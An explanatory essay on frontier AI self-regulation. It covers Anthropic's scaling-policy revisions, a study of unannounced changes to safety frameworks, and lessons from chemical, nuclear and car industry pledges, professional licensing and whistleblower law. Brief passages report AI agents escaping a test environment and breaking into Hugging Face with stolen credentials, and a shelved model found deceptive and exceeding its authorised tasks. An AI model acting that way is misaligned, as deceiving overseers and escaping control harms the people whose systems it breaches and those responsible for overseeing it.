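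Under the policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a documented case that it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy, which replaced the threshold with a higher one and no longer required the documented case.

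Version 3.0 also ended the pledge to pause. Anthropic now keeps one list of what it will do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved some former commitments to the second list, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights. In exchange, it promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of public but nonbinding safety goals.

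Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the science of testing was too weak to show clearly when a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The political climate in Washington had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company, since the research institute RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

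Its main argument is the one from the race between two companies. If a careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. The argument is serious, but almost any developer that believes itself more responsible than its rivals could use it to justify not pausing.

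Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and later relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its model added little risk, even if that was untrue. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do, and they valued the risk reports because these also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worried that a company would attract less scrutiny for releasing a dangerous model after a frank report than for breaking a promise to pause, and that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They were also concerned that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

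Critics' main objection is that Anthropic let people believe it had made a stronger promise than it had. The exception was public, but Williams and Freund agree that many readers took the pledge as binding and that the company failed to correct them. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision. The timing supports the critics, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. The company acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others push ahead without strong safeguards, has not yet arisen.

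The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest on Anthropic's policy page when the company updated the page on 2 December. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still lists Anthropic's own commitments separately from its recommendations for the industry, and the two can differ greatly. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing level 3. It recommends that the industry adopt stronger security, which would probably have to be close to RAND's level 4, the state-resistant standard Anthropic had once promised to meet itself. Anthropic will follow the industry recommendations only if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

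Some of the later revisions tightened the policy. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval. The company has also met some of its non-binding goals. One was to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it finished in October 2026. A company may therefore meet goals that nobody can enforce, at least when they are technical projects that it wants to complete anyway.

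### Changes that companies did not announce

Anthropic announced the end of its pledge to pause and defended the decision at length. Companies also make many smaller changes to their frameworks, and readers need to be able to find these to tell whether a framework has become weaker.

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that adopted the best practice from every framework would have scored 52 per cent. Companies generally had not set numerical limits on acceptable risk or specified which capabilities would make them pause. The scores apply only to the versions assessed, and companies can change their frameworks at any time.

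Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments, old and new, across twelve revisions by seven developers, using every available public version of the twelve frameworks and any explanations the developers had published for their revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly the company bound itself, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result.

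Suppose a company changes "we will test every three months" to "we will test every six months". If the company says in its announcement that it will test less often, the change is announced. If it says only that it has updated its testing schedule, the change is partially announced, because readers know where to look but not what changed. If it does not mention testing, the change is silent.

Developers published some account of eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They announced 140 of these changes, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. Zhu's strict measure counts both the partially announced and the unannounced changes, which make up 64 per cent of the total (252 of 392). The lenient measure counts only the unannounced changes, which make up 30 per cent (118 of 392). The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of them.

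| Revision | Material changes | Not fully announced (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
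| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Some of the unannounced changes matter. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not mention this in its long explanation of the new version. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI progress substantially faster ("e.g. 2x") than in 2020–2024. It replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates" and removed the number, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

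Across all twelve revisions, developers changed 306 existing commitments, and in 230 cases, or 75 per cent, they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That share falls to a little under half if the changes also include the 173 commitments that were entirely new. By the strict measure, developers failed to fully announce 70 per cent of the weakened commitments and 52 per cent of the strengthened ones, and the gap ran in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the staff who write these accounts may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

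The percentages depend on how finely one divides a document. A company that loosens three related promises and mentions only the general topic has made three partially announced changes, or one if the promises are counted together. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell from 64 to 49 per cent. There is no comparable figure for other industries, so nobody can tell whether AI companies are unusually bad at announcing changes.

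A more serious limitation is that no human other than Zhu, who designed the study, coded anything independently. A Claude model made the first pass through the commitments, other runs and versions of Claude checked the results, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. Claude was also helping to assess its own developer, Anthropic, whose two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Two further Claude models rechecked a sample. Their labels often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was announced or only partially announced, but matched 94 per cent of the time on whether it was silent. The lenient figure is therefore more dependable, although a comparison with human coders would be a better test.

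Developers can make changes to their safety policies easier to check by publishing a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published one for every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2 except version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu checked the redline for version 3.1 and found all five material changes marked, including two that Anthropic had not fully announced in its written summaries. Neither California's law nor the EU's Code requires developers to publish redlines.

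### When companies hold back a model

Companies sometimes follow their own safety standards even when that means giving up a planned release. OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters covered the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. No regulator had ordered OpenAI to shelve it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

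The shelving is good evidence that a company's own standard can stop a release. It is weaker evidence about safeguards that protect only third parties, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix it. OpenAI's record that autumn was also mixed. Basu recounts that a day after the Reuters story, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

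Anthropic also held back, nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause does not require Anthropic to stop developing models, and the company can end it at any time.

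Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the decision. A single day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that restraint may sometimes cost a company less than was assumed in the race between Alder and Birch.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way a company could benefit from good conduct. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Safety frameworks may be an example, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of Anthropic's. But recruits can reward only what they can see, and they would have struggled to spot most of the changes that Zhu found. The effect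 is also likely to be weakest where a safeguard would make a company lose its lead.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

If several companies would each slow down provided the others did, they could in principle sign a contract with penalties for breaking it. In the United States, competition law makes signing such a contract legally risky.

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to release products later, or to improve them more slowly, limits what customers can buy, much as a cartel's production quotas do. A safety motive may not make such an agreement lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless and dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument, holding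 that competitors cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers brought an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, since companies can lawfully reach the same decision separately. A chief executive does not enter an agreement merely by telling an interviewer that the industry should slow down. But winning plaintiffs in private antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, so even a modest chance of defeat may discourage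 companies from talking to each other.

The features that would make a joint pledge work also increase its risk under competition law. A precise, mutual promise with a penalty for breaking it could end the race between developers, but it would also look most like a cartel. A vague promise by one company carries little legal risk and gives its rivals little reason to trust it. Anthropic has tried to get round this problem by promising to follow its recommendations for the industry if other developers do. Because Anthropic makes this promise alone, it carries less legal risk than a contract would, but it doesn't oblige rivals to do anything in return.

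Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Whether companies need a waiver may depend on the work. Companies that share test methods or warn each other about a newly discovered danger are not restricting what they sell, so they run much less antitrust risk than companies that agree on release dates. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November 2026, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance would help companies share information more than it would help them agree to slow down.

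Competing companies can legally join in asking a legislature to slow them all down. Amodei has proposed legislation that would require outside evaluators inside AI companies, limit how fast AI systems can be used to improve themselves, and control the pace of frontier development.

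## Self-regulation in the chemical, nuclear and car industries

Chemical manufacturers, nuclear utilities and carmakers all made collective promises about safety or pollution long before AI companies did. Their results are easier to judge because there are years of data on toxic emissions, reactor shutdowns and exhaust gases. The nuclear scheme has a good reputation, but the other two disappointed even some of their supporters.

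### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole industry's reputation suffered because, according to polls, most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member company to adopt it.

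Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes covered what companies should organise, but not what they should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders, but at the time of the study it had never done so.

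King and Lenox tested the programme with data from a federal register to which American factories must report their toxic emissions. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the rest served as the comparison group. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and line of business.

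Members improved on this measure more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, a stricter test that can detect an effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore hesitate to conclude that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it did not make members improve faster. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise progress while falling behind its competitors.

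Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, but so were companies that polluted heavily for their line of business. If a heavy polluter joins, outsiders who cannot inspect its plants will find it harder to tell it apart from cleaner companies, an effect King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". After an accident, it can argue in court that it followed accepted practice. It can also learn from cleaner members, but it gets the first two benefits even if it changes nothing.

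The association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado used data from 821 plants to compare members' plants with others between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had, on average, no statistically discernible effect on emissions (*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

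The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that by 2002 the association had replaced its codes with what the programme's vice president called a "modernized management system". Certifiers may have been checking the wrong thing, since an auditor can confirm that a company has a system for reducing pollution even if its pollution has not fallen. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by confirming that a developer followed its safety framework without checking whether the framework makes its models safer.

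### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it continuously. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants.

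INPO's members promise to meet standards that often go beyond the law. Inspectors visit each plant about every two years, and a full review usually takes a team of 18 to 25 experts. They watch the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies and examine its maintenance, training and management. Some of the experts work at other utilities, which lend INPO hundreds of people a year for short assignments. These experts also take home ideas for their own plants.

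INPO scores each plant from 1 to 5 and gives the result to the utility's chief executive in person. Chief executives must also attend a meeting to discuss the evaluations, according to the Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about some of its coal-fired units.

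A poor evaluation can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because INPO shares its reports with the industry's collective insurer. If a utility does not improve, INPO can take the matter to its board and eventually suspend its membership. INPO keeps its reports from the public so that plant staff will speak frankly. But if it discovers a breach of federal rules, it must make sure the NRC finds out.

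In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees judged this system a surprising success. King and Lenox list several advantages he identified in the nuclear industry that chemical companies lacked. The nuclear industry had few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish a utility for ignoring INPO. INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

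According to INPO's own figures, unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer and workers' collective radiation dose is near its lowest ever. Because every operator joined INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry. The NRC also inspected the same plants throughout. The record is therefore good evidence for combining self-regulation with a strong public regulator, but it cannot show how much INPO would achieve without one.

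### The European carmakers' pledge

In 1996 EU governments decided that the average new car should emit no more than 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The European Parliament wanted binding limits, but the European Commission negotiated with the carmakers instead. In July 1998 their association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would average 140 grams by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. The text of the pledge is in the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998).

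The Commission could check the pledge well because national governments would supply data on newly registered cars. But the carmakers had made it collectively. The eleven companies agreed only to "make every endeavour to contribute", and the Commission would not publish any individual company's results in its reports. If a company that sold a tenth of the cars cut its average emissions by 10 grams, it would pay the full cost, but the industry's average would fall by only 1 gram, and companies that did nothing would share the credit. If the industry missed the target, nobody would pay a fine, and the Commission would only consider proposing a law.

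ACEA had given an estimated range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, and the Commission had promised a thorough review if the industry missed it. The actual figure was 163.7 grams, so the industry did not trigger the review. Emissions fell by only 2.9 grams over the next three years, although ACEA had predicted that progress would be slow at first and then speed up. In 2008 the average was 153.3 grams, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010). The companies had made roughly 70 per cent of the cut they had promised.

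Average CO2 emissions from new cars fell by 4.7 grams per kilometre in 2008, more than in any of the previous seven years. The European Commission had announced in February 2007 that it would propose binding limits, and *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (Transport & Environment, 2009) suggests that carmakers introduced fuel-saving models partly in response. It also credits record oil prices and new car taxes, and a recession began in 2008, so the threat of law was probably only one of several causes.

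The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a target of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, which it phased in between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer received its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and the Commission had to publish each manufacturer's results. Companies could still combine their targets, but they had to nominate one member of the group to pay any penalty. A company that registered a million cars averaging 5 grams above its target would owe €235 million for 2015, or €475 million for 2019.

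### How frontier AI compares

Andrew King has since studied what successful programmes have in common, and in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he emphasises impartial evaluation and outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation. The three industries suggest that companies also need a reason to care about one another's conduct, although that alone is not enough.

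Nuclear utilities have a reason to police each other, because a serious event at any plant "creates challenges for the entire industry", as INPO's Jeff Place says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Chemical companies also had a reason after Bhopal, because they shared a reputation. But King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think instead of reducing pollution. Carmakers had even less reason to police each other, since one company's emissions did not put customers off another's cars.

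A catastrophe caused by one AI developer would probably lead governments to restrict all of them, so developers have some reason to watch each other. The comparison with nuclear power is weaker for smaller accidents, because customers who lose trust in one company's model can switch to another's, and a developer may gain from a rival's failure. Some developers also have little reason to care what the American public thinks of the industry, for example because they operate abroad. INPO has begun to face a similar problem. Place says it has had little communication with some new companies designing very small reactors.

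Inspection by peers would be harder to arrange in AI. Most people who understand how to build a frontier model work for a frontier developer, and an Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI would learn valuable secrets. INPO forbids members to use its information for competitive advantage, a rule that is easier to keep when companies hardly compete. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US national commission suggested that oil companies might adopt INPO's approach. Scientific American's *Safety First* reports that this would be difficult, partly because oil rigs vary more than reactors do and the companies might need an exemption from antitrust law. Both obstacles apply to AI. Developers could use independent evaluators instead, but the evaluators would still lack an agreed standard for a safe model, whereas the NRC has numerical safety goals for reactors.

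The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to INPO in AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to support safety research, identify good practice and share information. They did not set it up to inspect its members, score them or report them to a regulator, so its design is closer to early Responsible Care than to INPO. Its membership looks better than Responsible Care's did, with no sign that the weakest companies joined to deflect criticism. The Forum's members had the best scores on the White House commitments, although those scores measured only what companies published.

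A threat of law works best when it falls on the company that misbehaves. The NRC can shut down a single plant, whereas the Commission threatened carmakers with a law that would bind all of them, however careful they were. In the EU, the Commission can now fine individual providers of general-purpose AI models. American frontier developers have no licence that a regulator could revoke and face only small fines in California, so an American INPO for AI would have a much weaker regulator behind it. Developers could create some of the missing pressure by setting up a collective insurer that charged careless members more, though it could not cover a catastrophe.

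### Whether self-regulation delays law

Self-regulation can also benefit companies by delaying legislation. In 1998 ACEA wrote that it assumed its commitments, as long as it honoured them, were a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new rules on fuel consumption or carbon dioxide. The European Parliament had called for binding limits in April 1997, and the first ones applied in January 2012. The EU's own 120-gram target slipped as well. IEMA's *Carmakers fail to deliver on CO2 cuts fuel consumption* (2006) reports campaigners' complaints that the Commission had "informally postponed" it to 2012.

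The pledge probably doesn't account for all of those 15 years, since EU legislators might have taken a long time to agree on limits anyway. Meanwhile, emissions fell, and governments built the monitoring system that the 2009 regulation later used. But the pledge gave the Commission a reason to wait, and for a decade no carmaker faced a penalty for falling behind.

Delay is less of a danger when the body that polices an industry does not also lobby for it. INPO stays out of legislative campaigns for nuclear power because campaigning could damage its credibility. The chemical companies' association, by contrast, was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation. The American Petroleum Institute writes safety standards for the oil industry and also lobbies for it.

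Legislators can also decide in advance what will happen if a pledge fails. Suppose that in 1998 the EU had passed a limit of 140 grams that would bind each carmaker from 2009 if the industry missed its target. Carmakers would still have had ten years to find the cheapest way to comply, but they would have gained much less by waiting.

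## Professional codes, licensing and the duty to speak up

INPO and Responsible Care set standards for companies, while a profession sets them for individuals. Its members carry the same duties from one employer to the next, and those duties sometimes require them to refuse what an employer asks. Doctors and structural engineers have such duties, but AI researchers mostly have only their consciences and employment contracts.

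### How a profession binds its members

Newcomers to a profession learn its standards during training from people who already work by them, and accept a duty to put a client or the public ahead of their own interests. Exams and licences control who may enter, and a disciplinary body hears complaints and can take away a member's right to practise.

Patients can sue a negligent doctor for malpractice, and a medical board can withdraw the doctor's licence. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that this legal backing helps doctors police one another, because everyone can see the consequences of misconduct. The paper cites a meta-analysis which found that the mere existence of a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes have an effect only when organisations build them into their culture and actively enforce them.

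Engineering licensing often begins after a disaster. Texas created its licensing board in 1937, after an explosion at the New London School killed nearly 300 students and teachers, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, an article by the chairs of a task force on the question, lists what a typical American applicant needs: an accredited degree, a pass in an eight-hour exam on engineering fundamentals, four years' experience, a pass in a second exam and references from licensed engineers. It also notes that hundreds of people may help to design a bridge, but only the engineer who authorises the design for submission to the state needs a licence.

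Suppose the engineer thinks the columns are too thin and refuses to sign. Her employer can dismiss her but would then have to find another licensed engineer, who would risk a fine or the loss of a licence by signing. Licensing therefore makes her refusal harder for the employer to bypass than an objection based on conscience alone.

### Four gaps between AI and medicine

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of which closely resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought the resemblance was falsely reassuring because AI development lacked four things that help principles work in medicine: common aims backed by duties, a professional history, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

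Doctors share the aim of making patients well, and the law obliges them to put patients' interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Since Mittelstadt wrote, California and the EU have placed safety duties on companies, but not on the researchers who work for them, so most of this gap remains. Agreeing on an aim may be easier for catastrophic risks than for the principles he discussed, such as fairness. People mean very different things by a fair algorithm, but hardly anyone thinks a model should help to kill thousands of people, even if they disagree about how large a chance of that is tolerable.

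Medicine developed its norms over centuries, often after scandals. Atrocities in Nazi Germany, for example, led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947 on human experiments. Frontier AI may have had its first comparable shock in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had worked on the investigation. An older profession would probably have had policies ready for such an investigation, but OpenAI was still developing its own while the investigation was under way, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni).

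Methods for applying principles have improved most since 2019. Hospitals use ethics committees and precedents to turn a principle into a decision about a particular patient. AI companies now use safety frameworks for a similar purpose, but all twelve frameworks received low scores, which suggests that these methods are far from proven.

Companies are more accountable now that authorities in California and the EU can fine them, but accountability for individuals has hardly changed. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest societies for computing professionals, can expel a member who breaks its code, but the member can keep working. Mittelstadt might not object to legislators starting with companies, since he warned that professional codes can direct attention to unethical individuals and away from the businesses that employ them.

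### An experiment with the ACM code

The ACM adopted a code of ethics for computing in 1972 and revised it in 2018. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code's effect on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

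Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas and, for each, picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, among students or professionals.

One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars kept emissions within legal limits only when it detected an official inspection. Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would write the test-evading software, including 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics.

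A vignette study records what people with nothing to lose say they would do. It can't show what they would do with a manager pressing them and a mortgage to pay. Some people who give the honest answer on a questionnaire would give in at work, while others might find a third option that the questionnaire did not offer.

The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. On a vignette about the responsibility to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who had seen the code chose one particular answer, against 59 per cent of the others. By a rough calculation, the gap between groups of this size would have to be about 18 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general reminder rather than with no reminder.

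Reading a code once is much weaker than training for years under people who follow it, with a disciplinary panel to enforce it. The result is therefore evidence that publishing a code is not enough by itself, as the meta-analysis also suggested, but it is little evidence about what a full profession could do.

McNamara and colleagues also found that none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the software. The other students were significantly more willing. Nobody had assigned the story, so perhaps the students who follow such news are already more conscientious. Still, teaching future AI researchers about past disasters would take little effort, and medical students learn from past disasters in medicine.

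### The attempt to license software engineers

In June 1998 the Texas board recognised software engineering as a discipline in which it could license engineers. It asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, to help set standards for the exams. In May 1999 the ACM's council declared licensing premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. A year later the ACM withdrew from its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely associated with licensing.

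The ACM (2002) gave two main reasons for opposing the licensing of software engineers. They could get a licence only by qualifying as Professional Engineers, which meant studying subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The public would also take a licence as an assurance that its holder could produce consistently dependable software, and nobody yet knew enough to give that assurance.

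A more basic problem, which the task force raised, was that nearly all states exempted engineers who worked for a company, and companies wrote almost all safety-critical software. A licensing law would therefore have missed almost everyone who wrote it. In 2001 about 40 per cent of American civil engineers held a licence, compared with 10 per cent of electrical engineers. Civil engineers more often need one because the state has to approve the buildings and roads they design.

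Four years into the Texas licensing scheme, two sceptical professors judged in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that it had had "practically no effect". The professors had renamed their software engineering course "software construction", but none of their students had asked about a licence.

A national licensing exam for software engineers followed in 2013. NCEES, the council that runs American engineering licensing exams, reported that only 81 people had taken it in its first five sittings, and ended it after April 2019. Candidates first had to pass the general fundamentals exam, and IEEE-USA pointed out that many competent software engineers lacked the background for it. An easier route might have attracted more of them, but a license would still have given a company's programmers no new rights.

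### Whether to license AI developers

Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as police facial recognition. He found it odd that governments license professionals who serve the public but not the people who build systems to replace those professionals' judgement. Under Hadfield's regulatory markets, described earlier, governments would instead license the private regulators that developers hire.

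The objections from 1999 are stronger for frontier AI. Examiners need a settled body of knowledge, but an engineering exam typically took three years to update, and the science of AI safety changes faster than that. People might again expect more from licence holders than those holders could deliver, since no researcher can reliably certify that a frontier model is safe. Large teams build these models, and often nobody on the team fully understands the system. Strict entry rules could also shut out useful people. The Rice professors feared that licensing would stop leading researchers from advising companies, and many AI researchers trained in mathematics or physics, or have no degree.

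Licensing the whole workforce therefore looks like a bad idea, but the bridge example suggests a narrower requirement. A state could require one qualified person at each frontier developer to sign a statement before a release, confirming that the company had run the tests in its safety framework and reported the results honestly. She would vouch only for facts she could check, not for the model's safety. The state could bar her from signing again if she lied. Legislators would have to leave out the usual exemption for company employees, or the scheme would fail as licensing did for software.

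This would also expose the signatory to lawsuits. American courts have rejected malpractice claims against software engineers partly because theirs is not a licensed profession. The task force feared that once engineers had licences, courts and insurers would decide what good engineering was. That risk is smaller when signatories vouch only that their reporting is honest, which courts already know how to judge.

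Voluntary certification would be easier to introduce but, like other pledges, it works only if employers value it. An employer in a hurry may prefer staff who are less likely to refuse a task.

### Employees who see the hazard first

Professional ethics matters most for hazards that no statute can list in advance. Employees often notice these hazards long before a regulator could.

The warnings that OpenAI executives dismissed before the Hugging Face break-in seem to have been about a hazard of this kind. Months earlier, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives,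 who cited the New York Times. OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers built those monitors with hindsight, but the replay suggests that the two employees had identified an important gap.

Warnings inside a company work only if managers are willing to listen. Volkswagen's engineers told their managers they objected to the emissions software but did not go to the authorities, and the cars stayed on the road.

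Employees can also act together. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. In 2018 Google declined to renew a Pentagon contract that had upset its staff, though the organisers of a later walkout said the company had demoted or sidelined them. A company would find it hard to fire 394 skilled people, so signing a petition is safer than giving a warning alone. But petitions suit questions that everybody in the company already knows about. If only three people have seen a worrying test result, they can't collect hundreds of signatures without spreading confidential information, and the company can easily fire all three.

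### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Someone who reports a hazard may lose their salary, shares and future job references, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Even a conscientious person may therefore stay quiet, so legislators have tried to improve the incentives to report.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's frontier AI law. Employees who have reasonable cause to believe their report are protected even if it turns out to be wrong. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports each quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

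The rules of proof favour the employee. Suppose a company dismisses a researcher a week after she reports a danger, and says she was always late. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can temporarily block the dismissal, and has to consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from speaking up.

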